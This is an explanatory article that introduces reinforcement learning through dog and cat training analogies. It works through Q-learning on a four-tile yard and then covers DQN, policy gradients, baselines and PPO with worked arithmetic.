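# Reinforcement learning from rewards, explained through animal training

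## What does training a machine by reward share with training a dog?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores what it did, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Developers used it to train AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and for part of ChatGPT's training, according to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025). The word "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of animal learning, and people still usually explain the method with the example of a trainer rewarding a dog with treats.

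In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to teach a dog at home to touch the handle of a low cupboard door with its nose. The dog should be hungry, and the trainer needs a "cricket", a small noisemaker with a high-pitched sound, and pieces of food so small that thirty or forty of them barely reduce the dog's appetite. The trainer first sounds the cricket, tosses a piece of food, waits half a minute, and repeats this until the dog turns at the sound and heads straight for the spot where the food lands. The sound is now a marker, a signal after which the animal has learned to expect food. (Skinner's term was "conditioned reinforcer".) Skinner wanted a marker because tossed food arrives too late. He wrote that a delay of even one second "destroys much of the effect", though real dogs may not need such speed.

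During the lesson itself, the trainer may not touch the dog, talk to it or coax it. If the dog just sits there, the trainer sounds the cricket and gives it a piece of food for any movement at all. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer rewards only a turn towards the cupboard, then only a step closer, then only a movement that brings its nose near the handle. If the trainer withholds the reward too long at one stage, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to go back to rewarding that. Rewarding steps towards a behaviour is called shaping. Skinner said the whole lesson takes five minutes or less, even for a beginner, though he gave no timings for individual dogs.

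The basic terms of reinforcement learning all have a counterpart in that room. The agent is the learner that chooses actions, here the dog. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its choices, including the floor, the cupboard and the trainer with the cricket. A state is the situation the agent is in when it chooses, such as standing a metre from the cupboard with its back turned, and an action is what it does next, such as turning its head. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Learning, for a dog or a machine, is a change in this policy. At the start of the lesson the dog's policy is some mixture of sitting, sniffing and begging, and by the end it amounts to going up to the handle and touching it.

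In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores the agent after an action, and the reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to every state and action. Food is not a number, so it doesn't fit this definition exactly. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, liken the reward to a signal inside the animal's brain that food might set off, though they doubt that any animal's brain contains a single master signal of this kind. The same piece of food is also worth more to a dog before dinner than after it. Skinner's tiny portions help with this by keeping the dog about equally hungry throughout the session, so that the last piece is worth roughly as much to it as the first.

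### The yard in numbers

We can do exact arithmetic with a simpler example. A dog is in a yard of four tiles in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with the house door at the right-hand end. It can move left or right. Moving right from tile 4 takes it through the door, where it gets one treat, worth 1, and the walk ends. All other moves earn 0. If it moves left from tile 1, it hits the fence and stays on tile 1.

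Mathematicians call a set-up like this a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a table of probabilities. Each entry, p(s′, r | s, a), is the chance that the agent lands in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. In the yard, every entry is 0 or 1. For example, moving right from tile 2 always leads to tile 3 with reward 0. The framework can also handle chance outcomes. On an icy day, that entry might be 0.8, with a 0.2 chance that the dog slips and stays on tile 2.

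The name refers to the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A dog on tile 3 has the same prospects whether it came from tile 2 or has been pacing all morning. But if the owner gives the treat only when the dog brings in a ball from tile 1, knowing that the dog is on tile 3 is no longer enough to predict the reward for going through the door, because the reward also depends on where the dog has been. Adding the missing fact to the state, so that "tile 3, ball in mouth" and "tile 3, no ball" are separate states, restores the property. This is why Sutton and Barto describe it as a restriction on the state rather than on the decision process. For a real dog, the state would have to include hunger and many other things.

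The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole future, and the return is the quantity that measures this. It adds up all future rewards, usually counting later ones for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next move, R₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In the yard γ is 0.9. A dog that walks straight home from tile 1 makes four moves and earns 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is

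0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 1 = 0.729.

The same walk has a return of 0.81 from tile 2, 0.9 from tile 3 and 1 from tile 4. If the dog starts on tile 1 and wastes two moves by going to tile 2 and back, it gets the treat on the sixth move and the return drops to about 0.59.

Returns let us compare policies. A dog that tosses a coin on every tile to choose its direction always gets home eventually, but from tile 1 it needs 20 moves on average, and its expected return is about 0.27. The policy "always go right" has a return of 0.729, the highest possible.

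The discount factor matters more than it may seem to. With γ = 0, the dog would care only about the next reward, so on tiles 1 to 3 left and right would look equally good. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, the coin-tossing dog and the direct one would both have a return of 1, so the dog would have no reason to prefer the shorter walk. Sutton and Barto set a version of this as an exercise, in which a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The robot doesn't improve, because every escape scores the same, however slow. A common alternative is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every move until it gets out. In the yard, the direct walk would then score −4 and the coin-tosser would average −20, so the dog would again have a reason to take the shorter walk.

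Classical theory assumes that the full table of probabilities and rewards is known, so the best policy can be calculated without the dog taking a step. Reinforcement learning drops this assumption, as ACM points out, and lets both the environment and the rewards be unknown to the agent. The dog doesn't know the layout of the yard or that there is a treat behind the door, so it has to walk around to find out.

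### Scores instead of answers

Much of machine learning is supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. To train the yard dog this way, a designer would label each tile with the correct move, such as "go right" on tile 1. The program would compare its choice with the label and correct any mismatch.

A reward carries less information than a label. On tile 2, the dog gets 0 whether it moves left or right, so it can't tell from the reward which move was better. Even when it gets 1 at the door, it can't tell whether another route would have earned 2. Sutton and Barto call labels instructive feedback and rewards evaluative feedback. The label is the same whatever the learner did, while the reward depends entirely on what it did. A trainer who pressed the dog's nose to the cupboard handle would be giving it something close to a label. Skinner's ban on touching and coaxing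 leaves the dog with only evaluative feedback.

This is a handicap for the learner, but it can be very convenient for the trainer. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a personal history that shares its main title with the textbook, Barto (2019) compares the source of the reward to a film critic, who can pan a film without a concrete idea of what it should have been. The critic doesn't even need to know what the agent did, as long as the critic can judge the results. Engineers who train a robot to walk may not know what voltage each motor needs at each instant, which a label would have to specify, but they can measure how far forward the robot moved and use that as the reward.

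An agent trained by reward has to search, because nobody tells it which action is right. It must try several actions and compare the results, and it must keep trying some that look worse than the best it has found so far. A dog that always repeats the first thing that earned food will never learn whether something else earns more, but if it is always trying new things, it will seldom use what it has learned. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Supervised learning, at least in its pure form, does not have this trade-off.

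### From puzzle boxes to the Turing Award

Animal trainers have used rewards for thousands of years, but the systematic study of how rewards work began in the 1890s, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in view outside. A cat could get out by clawing a wire loop, turning a button or pressing a lever. At first it would squeeze, bite and scratch at everything until it hit the mechanism by accident. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) reports that one cat, tested 24 times in a box with a loop at the front, took 160 seconds to escape on the first trial, then 30, 90, 60 and 15, and by the end 6, 6 and 7. The times fell unevenly, as one would expect if early successes were largely luck. Thorndike ran similar trials on three small dogs, which struggled far less vigorously than the cats.

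Thorndike drew the law of effect from these experiments. When satisfaction closely follows something an animal does, that action becomes more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Actions closely followed by discomfort become less likely. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the bigger the change. To keep the law from being circular, Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

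That definition has lasted better than the rest of the law. In a later textbook chapter, *Reward and Punishment*, Staddon reports that closeness in time between act and reward is very important for learning but not sufficient. He also thinks Thorndike focused too much on the one successful act. In Staddon's account, rewards work largely by eliminating the useless scratching and mewing, which leaves the useful act.

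Alan Turing applied the idea to computing in a 1948 report. He sketched a "pleasure-pain system", a machine that would make random choices where it had no instructions, cancel them after a pain signal and make them permanent after a pleasure signal. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position in the game, with coloured beads inside representing the possible moves. To choose a move, he drew a bead at random. After each game he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result. The beads in the boxes were the machine's policy, which anyone could read by counting them.

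Research on learning by trial and error then dwindled, partly because, by Andrew Barto's account, researchers believed they were studying it when their programs in fact learned by correcting errors against known answers. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, did the most to revive it. In 1972 he proposed that single neurons are hedonists, each adjusting its connections to get more of a local kind of pleasure and less of a local kind of pain. In the late 1970s a project at the University of Massachusetts examined whether the idea was new and worth pursuing. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. They concluded that learning by the law of effect had largely dropped out of artificial intelligence and that Klopf's idea was promising.

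Over the following decade, they and others combined this work with optimal control theory, a separate line of work in engineering that produced the Markov decision process. In March 2025, ACM gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for developing the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of reinforcement learning.

### Who supplies the reward

Those foundations don't cover where the rewards come from. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts with states, actions and a stream of rewards, and uses them to improve the policy. Sutton and Barto treat the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside the robot or animal, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

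Evolution has already made food rewarding to a dog, so the trainer only has to decide what the dog must do to get it. A program has nothing to maximise until somebody writes a reward function. Sutton and Barto say that designers often do this by informal trial and error, picking a reward, training the agent, looking at what it does, then adjusting the reward and starting again. One family of methods tries instead to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave out opinions about how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that is also rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

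The choice of what to reward can have odd results even with an animal. Thorndike let some of his cats out of the box whenever they licked themselves. They learned to do it, but the licking then shrank to little more than a turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue. He admitted that he did not know why. But he had opened the door for anything he accepted as a lick, so the cats gained nothing extra from a full wash.

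The yard dog's reward function gives 1 for going through the door and 0 for everything else. If we change only the reward, giving the 1 for reaching the fence beside tile 1 instead, the same algorithm will train the dog to walk away from the house.

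## How does the learner work out which action earned the reward?

The yard dog gets its treat on the last of its four moves. The first three earned nothing, but the dog needed them to get from tile 1 to tile 4. If a reward strengthened only the move just before it, the dog would learn to go right from tile 4 and nothing else. The problem is harder in longer tasks. A chess player may win because of a move made an hour earlier, and may have made several bad ones since. The learner has to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

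Most reinforcement learning algorithms deal with this by making predictions. Stepping from tile 3 to tile 4 earns no treat, but it leaves the dog one move away from a treat. If the dog already has some idea of how good tile 4 is, it can tell immediately that the step was good.

### The value of a move

The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Q stands for "quality", according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

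In the yard, with γ at 0.9, the Q-values for moving right are the returns of the direct walk home. Moving left delays the reward, but the dog can still get it. From tile 4, moving left puts the dog on tile 3, where the best possible return is 0.9, and the extra step reduces that to 0.81.

| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Move left | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

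A dog that had memorized this table would not need a map of the yard or the ability to plan. On each tile, it could compare the numbers for its two possible actions and choose the action with the higher number, because the numbers already account for later rewards.

The entries also depend on one another, which is what makes it possible to learn them. To see how, split the return into the next reward and everything after it:

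G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …)

The bracket is the return from the next state. An agent that acts as well as possible from there can expect a return equal to the largest Q-value in that state. The value of an action is therefore the reward it brings at once, plus γ times the value of the best action available next. In a yard where nothing is left to chance,

Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

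where s′ is the state the agent lands in, and "max" picks the largest value among the actions a′ available there. This is the Bellman optimality equation, after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. When chance plays a part, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

On the icy day, moving right from tile 2 has a 0.2 chance of a slip, so Q = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q. Solving for Q gives about 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 of a dry day.

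Anyone who knows all the probabilities and rewards can write one such equation for every action in every state and solve them together. The yard has eight such equations. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its equations would take the fastest computers of 2018 thousands of years. The dog has the further problem of not knowing the probabilities.

### Learning the values by walking

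In his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, Chris Watkins proposed Q-learning, a way to find the Q-values from experience alone. The agent starts with a table of guesses, often all 0, and corrects one entry after every move. It compares the value it had predicted for the move with a better-informed figure, namely the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

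δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The agent then closes part of the gap:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × δ

The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the agent moves its old estimate toward the new one after each move. At 1 the agent would discard its old estimate every time, and at 0 it would never learn.

Suppose α is 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the dog repeatedly walks straight home from tile 1. On the first walk, the steps to tiles 2, 3 and 4 produce no error, because the dog expected 0, got 0 and still expects 0. Going through the door brings a treat worth 1, but the dog had predicted 0, so the error is 1 and the value of moving right from tile 4 rises to 0.5. The table would look the same if the dog had wandered for ten minutes before finding the door.

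On the second walk, the step from tile 3 to tile 4 again brings no treat, but the best move from tile 4 now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and half of that, 0.225, becomes the value of moving right from tile 3. At the door the dog gets a reward of 1 where it had predicted 0.5, so the value for tile 4 rises to 0.75. On the third walk, the value for tile 2 rises above zero for the first time, to half of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101. Tile 3 rises to 0.45 and tile 4 to 0.875.

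| Value of moving right | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 walks | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 walks | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 4 walks | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| After 10 walks | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value spreads backwards from the door by one tile per walk. The first step from tile 1 gets no credit until the fourth walk, but after 20 walks its value is 0.728, almost exactly right. By then the errors have nearly vanished, because the learner expects the treat.

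The entries for moving left are still 0, since this dog has never gone left. Suppose it tries left from tile 3 after the third walk. It lands on tile 2, where the best move has a value of 0.101, so the entry for left becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.101, or about 0.046. The entry for moving right from tile 3 is 0.45, so the dog still has good reason to prefer going right.

### Why a click can stand in for food

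On the second walk, the step onto tile 4 became more valuable although no treat followed it, because the learner had come to value reaching tile 4 itself. A trainer's marker works in the same way.

Skinner's lesson began with the trainer repeatedly sounding the cricket and tossing food. We can treat "has just heard the click" as a state, running to the food as the action, and the food as a reward of 1. With α at 0.5, the value of that action after four pairings is 0.94, just as on tile 4. The dog then turns its head towards the cupboard and hears the click. It hasn't eaten yet, so the reward for the turn is 0, but the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.94 − 0, or about 0.84, so the head turn gains value before any food arrives.

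Sutton and Barto treat the reward R in the temporal-difference error as primary reinforcement, and the change in prediction, γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), as conditioned reinforcement. In 1943, before the algorithm existed, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that conditioned reinforcement passes backwards from the goal, which would help explain how animals learn when food comes late. Neuroscientists have since found that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles the temporal-difference error.

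The same rule predicts that a marker can lose its value. If the trainer clicks and gives nothing, the dog expected 0.94 and got 0, so the click's value halves to 0.47. A second unrewarded click halves it again. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist, described an experiment in which an assistant first taught a dog to salivate to a metronome by following the sound with food. The assistant then repeatedly showed the dog a black square, followed by the metronome but no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square alone. But each of these trials also weakened the dog's response to the metronome, because no food followed the sound. Sutton and Barto give this as one reason experimenters find it hard to build longer chains.

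### Waiting for the whole return

An agent could also learn without such predictions by finishing the walk, working out the return it actually got from each tile, and moving each tile's value towards that return. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo method, after the casino, because it averages over samples of what happened.

Monte Carlo looks better in the yard. After one direct walk with α at 0.5, the Monte Carlo dog has values of 0.365, 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 for moving right from tiles 1 to 4, while the Q-learning dog has learned a value only for tile 4.

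The advantage shrinks when the dog doesn't walk straight to the door. Suppose it goes from tile 1 to tile 3, turns back to tile 2, and then heads for the door. The return from tile 1 is now 0.59, and the Monte Carlo method moves the value of the first step towards that number, although the first step was fine. Q-learning attributes the lower return to the entry for moving left from tile 3, which was the actual mistake. A Monte Carlo learner also can't learn anything until the walk ends, and some tasks, such as running a power station, have no end.

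An example adapted from Sutton and Barto shows the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning. A dog has visited the porch eight times and found a treat there six times. It came from the garden on only one of those visits, and found no treat that time. If a treat is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the Monte Carlo estimate of the garden's value is 0, because the only walk through the garden ended without a treat. The temporal-difference estimate is 0.75, because the garden led to the porch, where the dog found a treat on three-quarters of its visits. The Monte Carlo estimate fits the past perfectly, but 0.75 is the better forecast if the treat doesn't depend on where the dog came from.

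They also ran a test in a row of five states with an exit at each end. The agent started in the middle and moved at random, earning 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. Averaged over 100 runs of 100 walks each, the temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to the true values than the Monte Carlo ones, but as of 2018 nobody had proved that either method is faster in general. One compromise between the two is an eligibility trace, where the agent keeps a fading record of its recent moves and gives each of them a share of every new error. The treat at the door can then change the estimate for tile 1 on the first walk.

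Learning from predictions is called bootstrapping, because the agent improves its estimates using other estimates. The risk is that those other estimates may be wrong. The errors disappear with further learning when the agent stores its estimates in a table, but they sometimes persist when it uses a neural network.

### Trying moves that look worse

So far the dog has walked right because we made it. A dog that chooses for itself can get stuck in a poor habit. Suppose a neighbour stands at the left-hand fence and gives a crust worth 0.3 to any dog that moves left from tile 1, which also ends the walk. The dog starts on tile 2, with every value at 0 and ties broken at random. If its first two walks end at the neighbour, moving left from tile 2 has a small positive value, while moving right is still at 0. A dog that always takes the move with the highest value will then go to the neighbour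 on every later walk. This gives it a return of 0.27, compared with 0.81 for going to the door.

The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule. The agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. If ε = 0.1, the dog picks at random one time in ten. Half of those picks are the move it would have made anyway, so it goes against its habit about one time in twenty. It will eventually reach the door, and value then spreads back from the treat until moving right from tile 2 has a higher Q-value than moving left.

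Sutton and Barto measured the benefit of exploration on 2,000 random problems, each offering ten actions with noisy rewards. An always-greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again. It averaged about 1 point per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. With ε at 0.1, the agent usually found the best action early, but it could never choose it more than 91% of the time because it kept experimenting. With ε at 0.01, it learned more slowly but would eventually have outperformed the agent with ε at 0.1. Designers often start with a high ε and lower it as the agent learns.

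Where the agent starts also matters, because it learns only about the places it visits. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the four-tile yard, and its learner was a cartoon dog that used Q-learning with ε at 0.1. The dog started on tile 4, beside the door, and went back there every time it got home. A teacher chose the rewards and wanted the dog to know the way home from every tile. If the teacher rewarded the dog only for going through the door, it would have little reason to leave tile 4. The best strategy was to lure or drive the dog to tile 1 first and then teach it to go right on each tile, which took 11 steps on average.

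Exploration can also be dangerous. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent has to cross a grid along the top of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, because its update uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. But with ε at 0.1, the agent sometimes steps sideways at random and falls. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. It learns a longer route away from the edge and scores better during training. An owner training a young dog beside a busy road may well prefer that the dog learn a safer route in the same way. If ε gradually falls to 0, both methods end up on the shortest route.

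### When the table comes out right

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the values in the table approach the true Q-values with probability 1, under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must stay within fixed limits. The agent must keep a separate entry for each action in each state and try every action in every state infinitely often. Either future rewards must be discounted or every walk must be certain to end.

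The last condition is that the learning rates used for each entry must add up to infinity over time, while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... satisfies this. Its sum grows without limit, so the agent can recover from any starting value. Its squares add up to about 1.64, so later corrections become small enough for random fluctuations to average out. The fixed rate of 0.5 in the yard breaks the rule about squares, and works only because nothing there is random. On an icy day, randomness would keep the values fluctuating for as long as the dog kept walking.

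Watkins and Dayan argued that no method could guarantee the best policy without trying everything infinitely often. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that an ε-greedy agent revisits everything only if the environment can't trap it. If the yard had a pit with no way out, a dog that fell in would stop learning about the tiles outside, no matter how much it explored.

The 1992 theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, but later work has begun to address the question. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025), for example, gives finite-time guarantees for a version of Q-learning that maximises the average reward per step. This version uses a separate learning rate for each entry, which shrinks as the agent revisits that entry.

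Before the table converges, its values are often too high because the update uses the largest of several estimates, which is likely to be an overestimate. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 but the agent's estimates are noisy, the highest estimate will almost certainly be above 0. In a test by Sutton and Barto, an agent could stop at once for a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many actions, each of which gave a highly variable reward averaging −0.1. Q-learning at first strongly preferred to move on, which was always a mistake. A variant called double Q-learning largely corrects this bias by keeping two tables, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

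### Replacing the table with a network

A table works for four tiles but not for a video game, where the agent sees images made of thousands of pixels and may never see the same one twice. The usual solution is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. The learner adjusts the weights a little to reduce the temporal-difference error, instead of changing one table entry. Since every state uses the same weights, what the agent learns from one image also changes its values for similar images.

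In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at the level of the best humans, using a neural network and a relative of Q-learning. Similar attempts in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force the program to explore.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the London company DeepMind revived the approach. Their deep Q-network (DQN) learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The researchers shrank each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last four frames at once, because a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving. Adding "ball in mouth" to the dog's state serves the same purpose. The reward was 1 when the score went up, −1 when it went down and 0 otherwise. The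 value of ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. After 10 million frames per game, DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

In 2015 the team extended this to 49 games, with 50 million frames of each, or about 38 days of play. The network started from scratch on every game, with the same design and settings. Sutton and Barto report that it outscored the best previous learning systems on 43 of the games and a professional games tester on 22. The tester had practised each game for only two hours, so the scores compare final skill rather than speed of learning. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN did about as well as random play. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) attributes failures of this kind to exploration rules such as ε-greedy, which work poorly when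 rewards are rare.

### Why a network can become unstable

Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail without a table. Suppose, for example, that a learner has a single weight, w, and values tile A at w and tile B at 2w. A leads to B, B leads out of the yard, and there are no treats, so both true values are 0. Start with w = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. For the move from A to B, the temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. But this also raises the value of B to 2.16, and the next error is 0.864. Each update raises the target by more than it raises the value of A, so if the learner keeps updating from this one move, w grows without limit.

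Moves out of B would stop this. With w at 1, leaving B produces an error of −2. B's value depends twice as strongly on w, so one update lowers w by 0.4. A dog that learns from its current behavior can't keep arriving at B without also leaving it, so the updates from arriving and leaving balance out. Problems can arise when the agent learns from a different mix of moves than its current policy would produce.

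Sutton and Barto use the name "deadly triad" for the combination of a network or other approximation in place of a table, bootstrapping, and learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. Any two of these are safe together, but all three may make the value estimates grow without limit. Q-learning with a network has all three, because it bootstraps and estimates the value of always acting greedily while the agent is still exploring. As of 2018, however, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent behaved ε-greedily, though nobody had proved that it couldn't.

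One of DQN's two main precautions was experience replay. The agent stored each move in a memory, along with the reward and the images before and after it, and trained on random samples from that memory. An agent that learns only from its latest moves sees long runs of nearly identical situations. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent whose best action is to move left, so that most of its new data comes from the left-hand side. If it then comes to prefer moving right, most of its new data comes from the right, and the preference and the data can drive each other back and forth. Training on random samples from a long memory smooths this out. The 1992 proof allows such a method because it doesn't require the agent's experiences to arrive in order.

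The other precaution, which the team added for the 2015 version, dealt with the moving target. They used a second copy of the network to calculate the targets and updated it only occasionally, so the targets stayed fixed between updates. In trials on five games, replay and the second network each improved scores considerably, and using both improved them much more. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) improved on random sampling by more often replaying moves that had produced large temporal-difference errors. The network with prioritized replay beat the one with random sampling on 41 of 49 games.

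In 2025 and 2026 researchers still use Q-learning and extend its theory, mostly for problems with few enough actions that an agent can easily compare all their values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents it to economists, who have long used Bellman equations in their models of saving and investment. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* applies it to the question of how likely an agent is to ever reach a target. Developers of language models mostly use methods that adjust the policy directly, but some of those methods also train a second network to predict the return and use its temporal-difference errors to judge each action.

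## How can rewards change behaviour directly, as in the training of language models?

Q-learning changes behaviour indirectly, through Q-values, which is awkward when there are many actions to compare. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and may have more than 100,000 to choose from at every step. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions in proportion to how well they turned out.

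Suppose a dog hears "sit" and can sit, bark or lie down. We give each action a preference, h, which can be any number, and turn the preferences into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

π(a) = e^h(a) / Σ e^h(b)

The sum runs over all three actions. When every preference is 0, each action has a probability of 1/3. In a language model, a neural network computes the preferences, so training adjusts the network's weights instead of adjusting the preferences directly.

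### From a score to a change in probability

The expected reward is the reward for each action times its probability, added up:

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

To improve the policy, we need to know how J changes when we nudge the preferences. This is the gradient of J, written ∇J, and it equals Σ R(a) ∇π(a). But the sum includes actions the dog didn't try, and the trainer rewards only what the dog did. We need to turn the sum into an average over the dog's own actions. Such an average counts each action in proportion to π(a), so we multiply and divide by π(a):

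∇J = Σ π(a) × R(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a)

The last fraction is the change in an action's probability relative to its present size. By a standard rule of calculus, this is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability, so

∇J = average of R(a) ∇log π(a)

Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the dog does each thing. A dog that sits nine times as often as it barks gives the trainer nine times as many chances to strengthen sitting, even if both earn the same treat. The division makes each bark count nine times as much as each sit, so sitting isn't strengthened more just because the dog already does it more often.

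Ronald Williams published the resulting method in 1992 as REINFORCE. After each action, the learner changes the preferences by α × R × ∇log π(a), where α is the step size. With the softmax, this raises the preference for the chosen action by α × R × (1 − its probability) and lowers the preference for each other action by α × R × that action's probability.

Suppose the dog sits and gets a treat worth 1, with a step size of 1. Its preference for sitting rises from 0 to 0.67, and its preferences for barking and lying down fall to −0.33. The chance of sitting rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and the chances of barking and lying down fall to 0.21 each. A second rewarded sit raises the chance of sitting to 0.72. The second update is smaller because sitting was already more likely. If the dog barks and gets nothing, the reward of 0 makes the update zero, so its preferences don't change.

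The logarithm also helps when there are several moves. The probability of a whole walk across the yard is the product of the chance of each move and the chance of each outcome in the yard. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the yard don't depend on the dog's preferences, so they vanish from the gradient. The dog can therefore learn by strengthening each move in proportion to the return that followed, without knowing how icy the yard is.

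### Judging a reward against what was expected

Suppose a trainer gives 10 treats for barking or lying down and 11 for sitting. Whichever action the dog tries gets a large boost. A sit raises the preference for sitting by 7.33, while a bark or a lie-down lowers it by 3.33. On average the preference for sitting rises by 0.22, which is the right direction, but the individual changes are so much larger that the dog would need many trials for this trend to show.

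The remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward. The average is 10.33, so a sit now scores +0.67 and a bark −0.33. The preference for sitting rises by 0.44 after a sit and by 0.11 after either of the others. The average change is still +0.22, but the swings have almost gone. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action never alters the average change, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and the effects of subtracting the same amount from every reward therefore cancel out.

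An action's advantage is its result minus the baseline. In a task with many states, the baseline should depend on the state, since a dog on tile 4 can expect more than a dog on tile 1. An actor-critic method trains the policy, called the actor, alongside a second learner, the critic, which predicts the return from each state. The critic's temporal-difference error serves as the advantage, so the actor can learn from a move before the walk ends.

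For the dog that tosses a coin on every tile, the expected return with γ at 0.9 is 0.34 from tile 2, 0.47 from tile 3 and 0.71 from tile 4. If the critic has learned these values, a step from tile 3 to tile 4 has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.71 − 0.47, or about +0.17, and a step back to tile 2 has an advantage of about −0.17. The dog can therefore learn to prefer going right even though neither step earns a treat. However, the critic's mistakes now affect the policy.

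### Limiting each change

A policy gradient is accurate only for the policy that produced the data. One big step can ruin a good policy, and the ruined policy then produces the next batch of data. But throwing the data away after one tiny step is wasteful, especially when each example is a long answer from a large model.

In 2017 John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a compromise, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The learner makes several updates from the same batch and keeps track of the ratio r between an action's new probability and its probability when the learner collected the data. It maximises the average of

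min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the dog gains nothing more from this sit once the chance of sitting has gone from 0.33 to 0.40. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.27. The "min" matters when the ratio has moved the wrong way. If sitting was good but its probability has fallen, the clip doesn't apply and the learner can still correct the mistake. PPO doesn't strictly forbid larger changes, since one long step can overshoot the limit. It only removes the reason to go further.

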